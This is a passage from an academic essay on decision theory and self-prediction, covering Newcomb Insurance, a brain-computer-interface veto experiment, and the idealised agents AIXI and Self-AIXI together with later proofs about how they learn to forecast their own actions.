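Spohn's model of the toxin puzzle suggests another way to reach the same numbers. If Tereza's decision causes both Death's prediction and her act, even a causal theorist can use 0.01 and 0.99. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) criticises Spohn's use of this idea in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box containing $1,000. Spohn treats your decision as made before the prediction, even if you have not yet thought about the question. Neal replies that people can reconsider and reach a quite different view. If Tereza can still change her mind after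 Death has written in his book, her final decision didn't cause the entry.

Neal also says that a person may know, while she deliberates, that she is initially inclined to take one box. This supports Hájek against Price's claim that she has no evidence. But Neal's analysis of the problem requires only probabilities for the prediction given each act, so she doesn't need a probability for the act itself.

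Liu and Price respond differently to models like Skyrms's, by treating each adjustment as a small piece of deliberation. When f has moved from 0.70 to 0.60, Tereza has a partly formed intention, and the 0.60 describes it. She can have this credence because it describes something she has already done. But she can't estimate how the next adjustment will turn out while she is making it.

This preserves the difference between making something true and finding out whether it is true, but gives up much of the strong thesis. Tereza has not yet decided whether to flee, but she assigns a probability to fleeing and uses it to work out what to do next.

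### Present and later choices without the ban

If the critics are right, present and later choices can both have probabilities. While Nora is deciding whether to buy the season ticket, she can think it 50 per cent likely that she will. She can also keep her estimate of 55 per cent for next Saturday and tell her friend that she will probably be at the pool.

The two kinds of choice would still differ in how evidence bears on them. At noon, the 0.3 chance Clara gives herself of being kind has to fit the evidence of earlier calls, and deciding to be kind won't raise it to one unless she can count on sticking to that decision. Once she is on the phone, she can still think she is 30 per cent likely to be kind. But on Joyce's view this gives her no reason to be cruel, and if she decides to be kind, she can be certain that she will be, whatever happened on earlier calls. In his footnote, Joyce excludes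 future deliberations from this freedom, so he distinguishes present from later choices much as Levi and Spohn do.

Tereza's case shows that a credence about a present choice can matter as evidence about something else, such as where Death will be. But her credence changes as she uses it, because her reasoning alters what she is inclined to do. Clara's credence of 0.3, by contrast, stays the same while she compares the call with the email.

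## Two choices separated by a shrinking interval

Ten minutes pass between Clara's decision to dial and her choice of what to say on the phone. If the gap were ten seconds, or a tenth of a second, it would be harder to say whether she had one choice to make and another to predict, or just one choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which what an agent should do depends on whether she has one choice or two, even if everything else stays the same.

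### Newcomb's problem with a bet added

Ahmed started from Newcomb's problem. Hugo can take either a closed box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Before he chooses, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected him to leave the transparent one.

Under causal decision theory, Hugo should take both boxes. The million is already there or it isn't, and either way he gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both. Under evidential decision theory, he should take only the closed box, because doing so is a strong sign that it is full. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential expected value of taking only the closed box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and that of taking both is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

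In Ahmed's version, Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty. The closed box contains 100 dollars if the predictor expected Hugo to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. After he has chosen, but before he opens the closed box, Hugo has to bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes he would take. If he bets that it was right, he wins 25 dollars or loses 75. If he bets that it was wrong, he wins 75 or loses 25. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the case in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* and gives these totals in dollars:

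| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Takes one box, bets "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Takes both boxes, bets "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Takes both boxes, bets "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

Suppose first that Hugo makes the two choices one after the other and is a sophisticated chooser, so he begins by working out how he will bet later. If he is 95 per cent sure that the predictor was right, betting "right" is worth 0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 75 = 20 dollars, and betting "wrong" is worth −20. He therefore expects to bet "right" whichever boxes he takes.

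This leaves the first and third rows. Taking both boxes would give him 25 dollars for certain. If q is his credence that the predictor expected him to take one box, taking one box is worth 125q − 75(1 − q), or 200q − 75, which is more than 25 if q is above one half. So under causal decision theory he may take one box or both, depending on what he thinks the predictor expected, but he bets "right" either way.

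Now suppose that Hugo chooses the boxes and the bet together, from among the four rows. Whatever the predictor expected, the first row is 50 dollars worse than the fourth, and the third is 50 dollars worse than the second. Switching from the worse row to the better one changes both the number of boxes and the bet, so Hugo wins in the same circumstances, but he wins 75 dollars instead of 25 and loses 25 instead of 75. Under causal decision theory, he should reject any option that is worse than another however the boxes are already filled, so he should reject both plans in which he bets "right", the only bet he would make if he chose in two steps.

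He then has trouble choosing between the other two plans, for the same reason Tereza had trouble choosing a city. The more he leans towards taking one box, the more likely it is that the predictor expected this, and the better it looks to take both, as in the fourth row. If he leans towards taking both, the second row looks better. Schwarz concludes that Hugo can't rationally settle on any plan and should remain evenly torn between these two. That assumes the predictor can't foresee how he would break a tie. If it can, the only stable state is to be torn between the two plans with the bet on "right", though he still can't rationally choose either.

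The number of choices Hugo has matters under causal decision theory but not under evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist would advise him to take one box and bet "right" in either case, because that plan is worth 0.95 × 125 − 0.05 × 75 = 115 dollars and the next best is worth 75.

Nothing relevant has to happen between Hugo's choice of boxes and his bet. He still wants as much money as possible, and he hasn't looked inside the closed box. He knows which boxes he took, but he knew that as soon as he decided. The gap could be a day or a second. Schwarz observes that if Hugo's beliefs and desires stay the same throughout, he might as well face both choices at once. Two choices faced at once seem to be a single choice about two acts, yet under causal decision theory, combining them changes the advice about the bet.

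Under the crowding-out thesis, what Hugo can predict also depends on whether the bet is a later choice. If it is, he can be almost certain, while still looking at the boxes, that he will bet "right". If he is choosing the boxes and the bet together, the strong thesis rules out his assigning any probability to betting "right", and even the weak thesis rules out certainty.

### Ahmed's argument and the reply from control

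Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, uses Newcomb Insurance against the simplest argument for taking both boxes in the original problem. That argument relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed assumes that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences of choices. But if Hugo takes both boxes and bets "right", he gets 25 dollars, and he knows that taking one box and betting "wrong" would have given him 75. A causal theorist who chooses in two steps therefore violates the principle for sequences, and Ahmed concludes that it is "completely unmotivated" for single choices as well.

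Schwarz rejects the step from single choices to sequences. He finds the principle appealing because people should make the most of the decision they are facing. While Hugo is choosing boxes, he can't yet place the bet, so he can't bring about any combination of boxes and bet. Schwarz compares him to a player in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who defects would have done best if her partner had cooperated, but that doesn't count against her choice, because she couldn't make him cooperate. Levi had made the same comparison with other people's acts when he objected to the plan form.

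Similarly, Hugo has no reason to regret taking one box. If he had taken both, he would now be betting "right" and would end up with 25 dollars, not the 175 he may think he could make by betting "wrong".

Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives a similar reply. He holds that an agent directly controls the options in the current decision but only indirectly controls a sequence of decisions. On his view, we should compare a single option with its alternatives, but a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational.

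On this view, Hugo has one choice if he controls both acts at once and two if he doesn't. Schwarz thinks he plausibly controls both if the two stages happen at the same time, but not if they happen at different times. Time matters only because it usually limits control. If Hugo could hand in a binding betting slip before he touched the boxes, he would control both acts even if nobody read the slip until the next day.

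He might be better off without the slip. In Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Hugo can also toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee everything except how the coin lands. If he has to choose a whole plan, he can rationally settle only on tossing the coin and betting "wrong". This plan is worth 125 dollars if the closed box is full and 25 if it is empty. The two are equally likely, so it is worth 75 overall. If he can't settle the bet in advance, he can take one box and later bet "right". The predictor will have foreseen this and filled the box, so Hugo gets 125 dollars.

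The coin plan is worth as much as the other course if the box is full, and 100 dollars more if it is empty. But controlling both acts makes the box less likely to be full. Schwarz concludes that someone who can bind his later bet shouldn't do so here.

These sums don't show which theory is better. Ahmed also endorses the argument that evidential theorists have the better theory because they end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers with a sequence of choices in which evidential theorists predictably end up poorer than causal theorists. He adds that for almost any pair of theories, one can find cases favouring either side.

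### A foot, a button and a red light

Hugo's story works with any gap, however short. People can stop an act they have set in motion only up to a certain point, which Matthias Schultze-Kraft, Daniel Birman and colleagues measured in an experiment published in 2016. Schultze-Kraft's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016), describes the experiment in detail.

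The team used the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the brain's motor areas. It starts more than a second before a spontaneous movement, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it. Some researchers had taken its early start to show that the brain has already decided to move by then. If so, a person who learned at that point that she was about to move might be unable to stop.

Each participant sat in front of a screen with her right foot just short of a button on the floor. When a circle on the screen turned green, she had to wait two seconds. After that she could press the button whenever she wanted, unless the circle had turned red. She earned a bonus for pressing before the circle turned red and for waiting longer to press. The researchers recruited 12 people but dropped two whose readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect. The other ten completed an average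 of 326 trials each.

In the first round, the red lights came at random times. The researchers then trained a computer program to distinguish brain activity in the last 1.2 seconds before a movement from 1.2 seconds of activity before the trial began. In the second round, the program checked the participants' brain activity every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when it detected a coming movement. The participants didn't know that anything had changed. Before the third round, the researchers told them that the computer was being used to predict when they would move, and asked them to be unpredictable. In 40 per cent of the trials in these two rounds, the program recorded its prediction but left the light green.

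The trials in which the red light was in use ended as follows, in per cent:

| | Random lights | Predicted, not told | Predicted, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| Began to move, then stopped | 2.2 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Red light, no movement | 30.1 | 33.5 | 30.0 |

The program caught people far more often than the random lights did, and knowing about it didn't help them. A later experiment, reported in *Suppress Me if You Can* (Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues, 2021), found no evidence that people can suppress their readiness potentials.

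To see how late a person could stop, the researchers compared the time of the red light with the moment when the calf muscle became active. People hardly ever moved if the light came more than about 200 milliseconds before that moment. If it came later, they couldn't stop the movement from starting, but they could often avoid pressing the button. The press came about 300 milliseconds after the muscle became active, and at some point during the movement it was too late to stop the press as well.

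The evidence for early cancelling is partly indirect, because a person who cancels early enough doesn't move, and the trial then looks like a false alarm by the program. But in the trials where the light stayed green, the program often predicted a movement more than 200 milliseconds ahead, and the person then moved. When the light was in use, movements after such early warnings almost disappeared. The researchers also looked for a second brain signal of preparation, which the program hadn't used. In trials with a red light and no movement, they detected it with 58.9 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent, so in at least some of these trials the person had been preparing to move.

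### When the act stops being open

Suppose a participant's calf muscle will become active in 100 milliseconds. If the light turns red now, she can no longer keep her foot still, but she may still be able to keep it off the button. The whole movement takes less than half a second.

The 200 milliseconds include the time she needs to see the light and respond to it. A signal from the brain's motor area takes only about 25 to 30 milliseconds to reach the calf, so conduction along the nerves explains little of the delay. Schultze-Kraft attributes the delay to the time a stop signal takes to catch up with a prepared movement, which earlier experiments had also put at around 200 milliseconds. The experiment therefore measures how late a warning from outside can be useful, but not how late someone could change her mind for reasons of her own.

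A review by the same research group, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (2016), cautions that the limit probably varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell when it has passed in any single trial. Estimates of the limit also vary. Matsuhashi and Hallett had earlier put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the movement, according to *Probing for Intentions* (2019).

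Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, a different paper with the same short title, asked 24 students to press a key whenever they felt like it and to hold back if they heard a tone. They played the tones at random times and used no predictor. Of the presses that came after a tone, about 65 per cent came within 250 milliseconds of it, compared with the 25 per cent expected if presses had been spread evenly over the second after the tone. This suggests that many of them were already too far along to stop. The result isn't an independent estimate of the 200 milliseconds, because Gavenas and colleagues measured the time to the key press and took their cut-off from the earlier experiment.

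Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, compared moments when people pressed a key to change a picture with moments when the picture changed by itself. Using brain activity, they could not reliably tell the two apart until about 100 milliseconds before the press, and they took this to show that the commitment to move comes late. Their reviewers replied that 15 participants were too few to rule out weaker differences earlier, and that the data contained hints of such differences.

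None of this conflicts with the crowding-out thesis, because the predictor was a computer program and the thesis restricts only the agent who is choosing. The participant had no access to the voltages on her scalp. In the second round she didn't know that the red light indicated a prediction. In the third round she could infer from the light that she had probably been about to move, but she didn't need that forecast to decide what to do, because she already knew to stop when the light turned red.

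### Clock time

One way to tell a later choice from part of the present one is to require a minimum gap between them, perhaps 200 milliseconds. This test is easy to apply, and the experiment gives it some support. If a person's second movement follows the first by less than her reaction time, she must have started it before she could respond to how the first turned out, so she could hardly have left it for later.

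But the 200-millisecond figure is for people reacting to a light with a foot, and even then it varies. It may not reflect a fixed time. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) reports that people could stop a partly begun movement until the force of a finger or hand on a sensor crossed a certain level, which they could presumably reach sooner on one trial than on another.

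Long gaps are a bigger problem for the test. Someone who decides today to take a holiday in eight months has made only one choice. Hugo's payoffs are the same whether he bets a day later or a second later, and if he hands in a binding slip, even a day's delay doesn't give him a second choice. A long gap therefore doesn't show that a person has two choices, though a very short one may be a reason to think she has only one.

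### What the present deliberation can settle

A second test is whether the agent can settle the matter by deliberating now. If she can't, the choice is a later one. Levi and Spohn define the scope of the thesis in a similar way, and Schwarz's reply to Ahmed depends on this test. It also gives the right answer about the holiday and explains why Hugo's betting slip would turn two choices into one.

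As it stands, however, the test counts too many choices as present. It includes the choice of holiday that the traveller leaves until June, because she could have settled it today. A choice should count as present only if the agent's current deliberation can settle the matter and is meant to.

It is also hard to say how firmly an agent must settle something. Suppose Hugo has no slip, but resolves to take one box and bet "wrong", for a guaranteed 75 dollars. When he comes to bet, he is still 95 per cent sure that the predictor was right, so changing his bet looks worth 40 dollars. If he knows he will give in, his resolution has settled nothing. If he is 90 per cent confident that he will hold out, the case is less clear. Under Spohn's strict requirement, he has not yet decided on the bet, because he thinks he might reconsider. But people are seldom sure enough of their resolutions to meet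 this requirement, so under it they would settle very little in advance.

An agent can also be wrong about which options remain open to her. Just before her foot moves, a participant may believe that she can keep it still when, by the researchers' measurements, it is too late. Levi and Spohn judge options from the agent's own point of view, so for them she has a choice as long as she believes she can keep her foot still.

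### New information or a fresh evaluation

Perhaps one choice counts as later than another only if something that could change the agent's mind happens between them. This would explain why people leave choices open, and why Spohn called it naive to fix a whole course of action when there is no need to. In the experiment, the red light was news that could change the agent's mind.

Newcomb Insurance is a counterexample if the news has to be about the world. Hugo learns nothing between choosing boxes and betting, but without a betting slip he can't decide how to bet while he is choosing boxes.

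A defender might answer that Hugo does learn which boxes he took. A reader of Schwarz's second post raised this point with a similar case. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay 60 dollars to swap it for the next one in the order, with A following C. The predictor has left nothing in the box it expected you to end up with, put 100 dollars in the next, and put an invoice for 100 dollars in the one after that.

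Suppose you have taken A. If the predictor expected you to keep it, A is worth nothing and swapping it for B gives you 100 − 60 = 40 dollars. If the predictor expected you to swap, A contains the bill and keeping it costs you 100 dollars, while B is empty and swapping costs you only the 60 dollars. Either way, you do 40 dollars better by swapping, and the same is true if you first took B or C. So under causal decision theory you pay 60 dollars for a box you could have taken for nothing at the start. If you had chosen a whole plan, you would have rejected every plan that included a swap.

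The reader had assumed that learning your own first choice doesn't count as new information, because you expected to learn it. Schwarz liked this way of putting it, and said that the result of a coin toss does count, because you couldn't have foreseen it. By this test, Hugo gets no new information before he bets, so his bet isn't a later choice.

The other half of the test, whether there is a fresh evaluation, gives a different result. When Hugo comes to bet, his choice of boxes is already fixed, and he can compare the two bets afresh. But people also re-evaluate their options many times within a single decision. Tereza went back and forth about fleeing to Aleppo, and it would be odd to say she made a new choice each time.

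New information isn't enough to create a second choice either, unless the person evaluates the options again. Before each trial, the participants had already accepted the rule that they could press unless the light turned red. When it did, they only had to follow the rule. They may have made one decision that covered both cases, much as someone can decide at breakfast to take an umbrella if it rains.

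### Independence from the present options

Under the last test, a choice counts as later only if the agent's forecast of it would be the same whichever present option she took. This test is attractive because, under the strong thesis, an agent can keep an overall forecast of a later act only if the act doesn't depend on her present options, as Nora's season ticket showed.

In the original version of Newcomb Insurance, Hugo's bet passes, since he expects to bet "right" whether he takes one box or both. It fails if he can also toss a coin to decide between these options. After a toss, the predictor is only 50 per cent likely to have been right, so betting "right" has an expected value of 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 75 = −25 dollars, and he will bet "wrong". Suppose he is certain to bet "wrong" if he tosses the coin and "right" if he doesn't. Then saying he is 80 per cent likely to bet "right" would imply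 that he is 20 per cent likely to toss the coin, which is one of his present options.

But the coin only gives Hugo another way to choose his boxes. It doesn't let him place the bet any earlier, and he still can't settle it in advance. In Hájek's more extreme pizza example, what he eats next Tuesday depends completely on what he chooses tonight, but he will still have to choose that dinner when the time comes.

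Two independent acts can also be part of a single choice. A traveller booking a train and a hotel together may see no connection between choosing a window seat and choosing a room with a bath, but she is still settling both in one decision. Under the strong thesis, she should give neither act a probability until she has made that decision.

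## A formal agent that chooses one step and forecasts the rest

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually settle in advance which acts belong to which choice. At each time step, the agent takes one action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The present choice is the action at the current step, and actions at later steps are later choices unless the agent can commit itself to several at once.

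AIXI and Self-AIXI are both idealised agents, but AIXI plans all its later actions, while Self-AIXI chooses only its next action and forecasts the rest. Clara did much the same when she chose between the call and the email.

### AIXI plans every step

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Because its environment is unknown, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It starts with more weight on the simpler ones and shifts weight towards those that predict its percepts well. The weighted average of their predictions is called ξ, and ξ(e | h, a) is the probability AIXI assigns to percept e if it takes action a after history h. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but Hutter presents AIXI in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) as a gold standard for practical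 programs to aim at.

AIXI gives each action a value, Q:

Q(h, a) = sum over e of ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γ × V(h, a, e)].

Here r is the reward in percept e, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. V is the value of the situation the agent will then be in. For AIXI, this is the value of the best action available there:

V(h′) = maximum over a′ of Q(h′, a′).

AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. Each Q contains a V and each V contains another Q, so the calculation takes a maximum at the present step and at every later one.

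AIXI therefore needs no probabilities for its own present or later actions. It assumes that it will choose the best action at each later step, as a player does when working backwards from the last move. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes AIXI with Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. AIXI's deliberation excludes more prediction than Levi intended, because he allowed agents to forecast their later choices.

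This can cause problems when an agent has good reason to distrust itself. Wyeth describes a robot, suggested by the researcher Samuel Alexander, that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. If the robot reasoned like AIXI, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It could remember every earlier failure and still not predict the next one, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them.

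### Self-AIXI takes one maximum

AIXI also has to search through its possible futures again after every percept. Game-playing programs such as MuZero reduce this work by training a model to predict the actions their search will recommend, then using the model to guide the search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) goes further with Self-AIXI, an agent that forecasts its later actions instead of searching through them.

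A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history it may have seen. Self-AIXI is uncertain which policy it is running. It keeps a list of candidates, gives each a weight, and raises the weights of those that predict its actions well. ζ is the weighted average of their predictions, so ζ(a | h) is the probability Self-AIXI assigns to taking action a after history h.

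The formula for Q looks the same as before, but the value of the next situation is now an average:

V(h′) = sum over a′ of ζ(a′ | h′) × Q(h′, a′).

The only maximum left is the one over the present action. To see where the forecast enters, take a future that lasts three steps. If the agent takes action a₁ now, the probability of one particular course of events is

ξ(e₁ | h, a₁) × ζ(a₂ | h, a₁, e₁) × ξ(e₂ | …, a₂) × ζ(a₃ | …) × ξ(e₃ | …, a₃),

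where the dots stand for everything that has happened up to that point. Self-AIXI multiplies the total discounted reward of each such course by its probability and adds up the results. The product has a factor of ξ for each of the three percepts, but a factor of ζ only for the second and third actions. Each of those factors is a conditional forecast, given a₁.

Suppose a robot can stop work now for a reward of 4 or start another job. If it starts, it will later choose between finishing, which pays 10, and giving up, which pays nothing. Leaving discounting aside, AIXI values starting at 10 and starts. If Self-AIXI thinks it would finish with probability 0.3, then

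value of starting = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3,

and it stops. It would start only if the probability were above 0.4.

Yet if the robot had started, it would have finished, because finishing would by then have been a present option and Self-AIXI would have compared 10 with 0 and taken the 10. Clara had good reason to believe her forecast of 0.3, but the robot's forecast of its own behavior is wrong.

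Two standard learning rules differ in a similar way. Both keep an estimate of each action's value and adjust it after every step. SARSA moves the estimate for starting a job towards the value of the action the robot takes next, while Q-learning moves it towards the value of the best next action available, whether or not the robot takes it. If a robot that is still learning finishes 30 per cent of the jobs it starts, SARSA's estimate for starting will stay around 3, and Q-learning's will approach 10. Like SARSA, Self-AIXI values a step by what the agent will do afterwards, but it can value starting a job before it has ever started one.

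Catt and colleagues also tested versions of the two agents simple enough for a computer to run. The Self-AIXI version did better than the AIXI version in three environments and equally well in two others.

### The probability of the present action

The mixture ζ also assigns a probability to the action Self-AIXI is choosing now, which the strong thesis forbids. This probability isn't a factor in the product above, but the agent uses it to work out what starting would reveal about its policy.

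Suppose the robot has two candidate policies, one cautious and one impulsive, with equal weights:

| | Weight now | Chance of starting | Chance of finishing, once started | Weight if the robot starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Impulsive | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The robot's overall probability of starting is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If it starts, the weight of the cautious policy falls to 0.5 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.25, because a cautious robot would probably not have started. Its forecast probability of finishing is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

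The calculation uses the 0.4 only as a divisor, to make the new weights add up to one. If both policies were half as likely to start, the overall probability would be 0.2, but the cautious policy's new weight would still be 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and the robot would still value starting at 3. The 0.4 is therefore idle in the way Spohn and Levi described, like Karl's probability of wearing shorts.

It does matter, however, that the impulsive policy is three times as likely to start as the cautious one (0.6 against 0.2). Under the strong thesis, the robot couldn't keep these two figures along with the weights while it was choosing, because together they imply the 0.4. It could keep the 0.3, just as Nora could keep her forecast of swimming given that she bought the ticket.

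In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that one equation in the original paper leaves out this step. It averages over the policies using the weights they had before the present action. The robot's probability of finishing would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Starting would be worth 5, so the robot would start.

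Wyeth and colleagues think the equation is a mistake, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper. They remark that it would turn Self-AIXI from an evidential decision theorist into a kind of causal one that looks one step ahead. The causal version would ignore the fact that starting is evidence that the robot is impulsive, because starting doesn't make it impulsive. Spohn's man at the pool likewise refused to treat his going as a sign of fine weather. The causal version wouldn't even use the 0.2 and the 0.6, so the robot's beliefs about how likely it is to start would have no effect on its choice.

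The causal version does better only because of the numbers in this example. If the cautious policy had a weight of 0.2, the robot would assign starting a value of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 and would stop, even though it would still have finished if it had started.

### Why the robot may never find out

Suppose the robot faces the same choice every morning. It can learn directly that it finishes the jobs it starts only by starting one.

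Sometimes the robot learns enough from stopping to start the next morning. In the example with the cautious and impulsive policies, stopping on the first morning is a sign of caution and raises the weight of the cautious policy from 1/2 to 2/3. The next morning, the robot forecasts a 0.42 chance of finishing and starting is worth 4.2, so it starts, and it goes on to finish.

But suppose both policies are equally likely to start, and the cautious one has a weight of 1/4. The forecast of finishing is again 0.3. Stopping now gives no evidence about which policy the robot is running, so the forecast never changes and the robot stops every morning.

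It wouldn't help to add the policy that the robot is in fact following, which never starts a job but would finish any job it had started. After many mornings, the robot might be 99 per cent sure that it was following this policy. But starting a job would rule that policy out, so when the robot considers starting, it has to suppose that it is following one of the other two, and its forecast of finishing is again 0.3.

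Cases like this cause trouble for the original convergence proof. Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. They first showed that its forecasts of itself become accurate along the histories it produces, so by those forecasts, no single change of action would gain it much. The robot meets this condition because it forecasts that starting would lose it 1.

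To get from there to AIXI's performance, they assumed that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the gap between its forecast value and the best possible value must not be much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. The robot violates this assumption because its forecast value after starting is 3 when the best possible is 10, while there is no gap after stopping. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in exotic cases.

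Wyeth objects that the assumption more or less presupposes the conclusion. His counterexample, which he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor, has the same form as the robot's choice. An agent wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it doubts that it would swim, it may never jump in. The assumption amounts to the agent already knowing that it would swim, though it has never tried.

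AIXI would jump in because it assumes that it will swim. Wyeth sees a trade-off, since the same confidence about its own later actions would make the robot keep going back into the radioactive room.

He also tried to prove a replacement theorem: an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing by its present rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent may still undervalue actions that its rule would never take, as in the example of the robot that is 99 per cent sure of its own policy.

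A learning agent therefore needs some reason to try actions that look worse than they are. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) proposes an internal reward for reaching situations in which the agent can bring about many different outcomes, but the paper relies on the original convergence result.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repairs the proof by adding random exploration. With a small probability τ, the agent picks any of its actions with equal chances, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest value. If τ is 0.02 and there are two actions, the robot starts on at least 1 per cent of mornings. Once it has started, finishing is the better action, so it finishes with probability 0.99. Its forecast of finishing therefore approaches 0.99, starting becomes worth 9.9, and from then on it starts on 99 per cent of mornings.

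The proof works because random exploration gives every short sequence of actions some minimum probability. In the robot's case, each sequence of two actions has a probability of at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Each sequence therefore keeps happening, and a Bayesian learner with the truth among its hypotheses can't stay badly wrong about what follows it. Kim and Lee conclude that the agent's shortfall eventually stays below a small amount that depends on τ. They no longer need to assume that the agent is sensible off-policy.

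But random exploration is dangerous for the swimmer. If it crosses between the islands once a day, with a 1 per cent chance of drowning each time, its chance of surviving 500 days is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 per cent. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation, and once it has drowned, no choice would do better. Catt and colleagues had not aimed for the strongest guarantees of this kind, partly because earlier work showed that agents satisfying them are certain to die.

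### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

Kim and Lee's proof still requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be one of its candidates, as the original proof did, and this is hard to arrange. If the candidates are all the policies that a computer could run, Self-AIXI's policy is too complex to be one of them. Adding that policy to the list changes Self-AIXI's forecasts, which may change its policy, and then the listed policy is no longer the one it follows.

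Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same device. The oracle sometimes answers at random, which avoids the contradiction that could arise when a program consults it about its own next action and then does the opposite. Bob, for example, refuses whenever someone gives him at least a 50 per cent chance of acting. If he asks the oracle whether he is more than 50 per cent likely to act, it says yes half the time, so he acts half the time.

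Wyeth and colleagues prove that a program with such an oracle could compute a version of Self-AIXI that forecasts itself using the class of policies computable in this way. The result holds even if the environment uses the oracle too. Ordinary programs can approximate some reflective oracles, and their answers eventually settle on the right ones, though nobody can know in advance how long this will take. Wyeth and colleagues don't address the assumption about sensible off-policy behavior, which Kim and Lee remove through exploration.

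Wyeth and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI may also describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. The comparison fits Clara, except that she may act badly when the time comes, whereas Self-AIXI always takes the action to which it then assigns the highest value.

### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change the weights it gives to policies, and its percepts change the weights it gives to environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes embedded Bayesian agents, which combine the two by considering hypotheses, called universes, that each predict both the agent's actions and its percepts. An agent's action can then be evidence about the world, including about other agents that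 resemble it. Agents might resemble each other because they are copies of the same AI model or because they separately found the same solution to a task.

Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent gives a weight of 0.8 to universes in which the other player is a copy that will choose as it does. In the remaining universes, the other player cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. If the agent is equally likely to cooperate in both kinds of universe, its choice doesn't change these weights. The other player is then 90 per cent likely to cooperate if the agent does and 10 per cent likely if it doesn't, so

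value of cooperating = 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

value of defecting = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

The agent cooperates. A causal decision theorist would always defect, because it would use the same probability q that the other player cooperates when evaluating either action. Cooperating would be worth 3q and defecting 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1, which is larger for any q.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential method partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. They also think it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent the effects of intervening on an action. They derive stable patterns of play from the method, drawing on Spohn's work on games, which allowed for causal links between the players' decisions.

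As defined, the agent violates the strong thesis, because its universes together give a probability to every action, including the one it is choosing. But it doesn't use this probability to rank its options. When it evaluates a policy, it replaces its forecast of its own actions with that policy and keeps only the probability of each percept given each action. In the example, it would cooperate whether it had thought itself 20 or 80 per cent likely to do so. An agent that stored only the conditional probabilities, as in Fishburn's model, would make the same choice without violating the thesis.

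In its simplest form, this agent plans all its later actions, as AIXI does. It therefore replaces its forecasts of later choices with plans too, although under the strong thesis it could use those forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues also describe more practical versions that plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

The agent does have to satisfy a condition close to the weak thesis. It calculates the probability of a percept given an action by dividing by the probability of the action, which is impossible if that probability is zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require "a grain of uncertainty", meaning that every action has some positive probability after every history. If there are at least two actions, none of them can then have a probability of one or zero, as Rabinowicz's weak thesis requires. For Levi, certainty of not doing something would remove the option, whereas here it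 would leave the agent unable to calculate the option's value.

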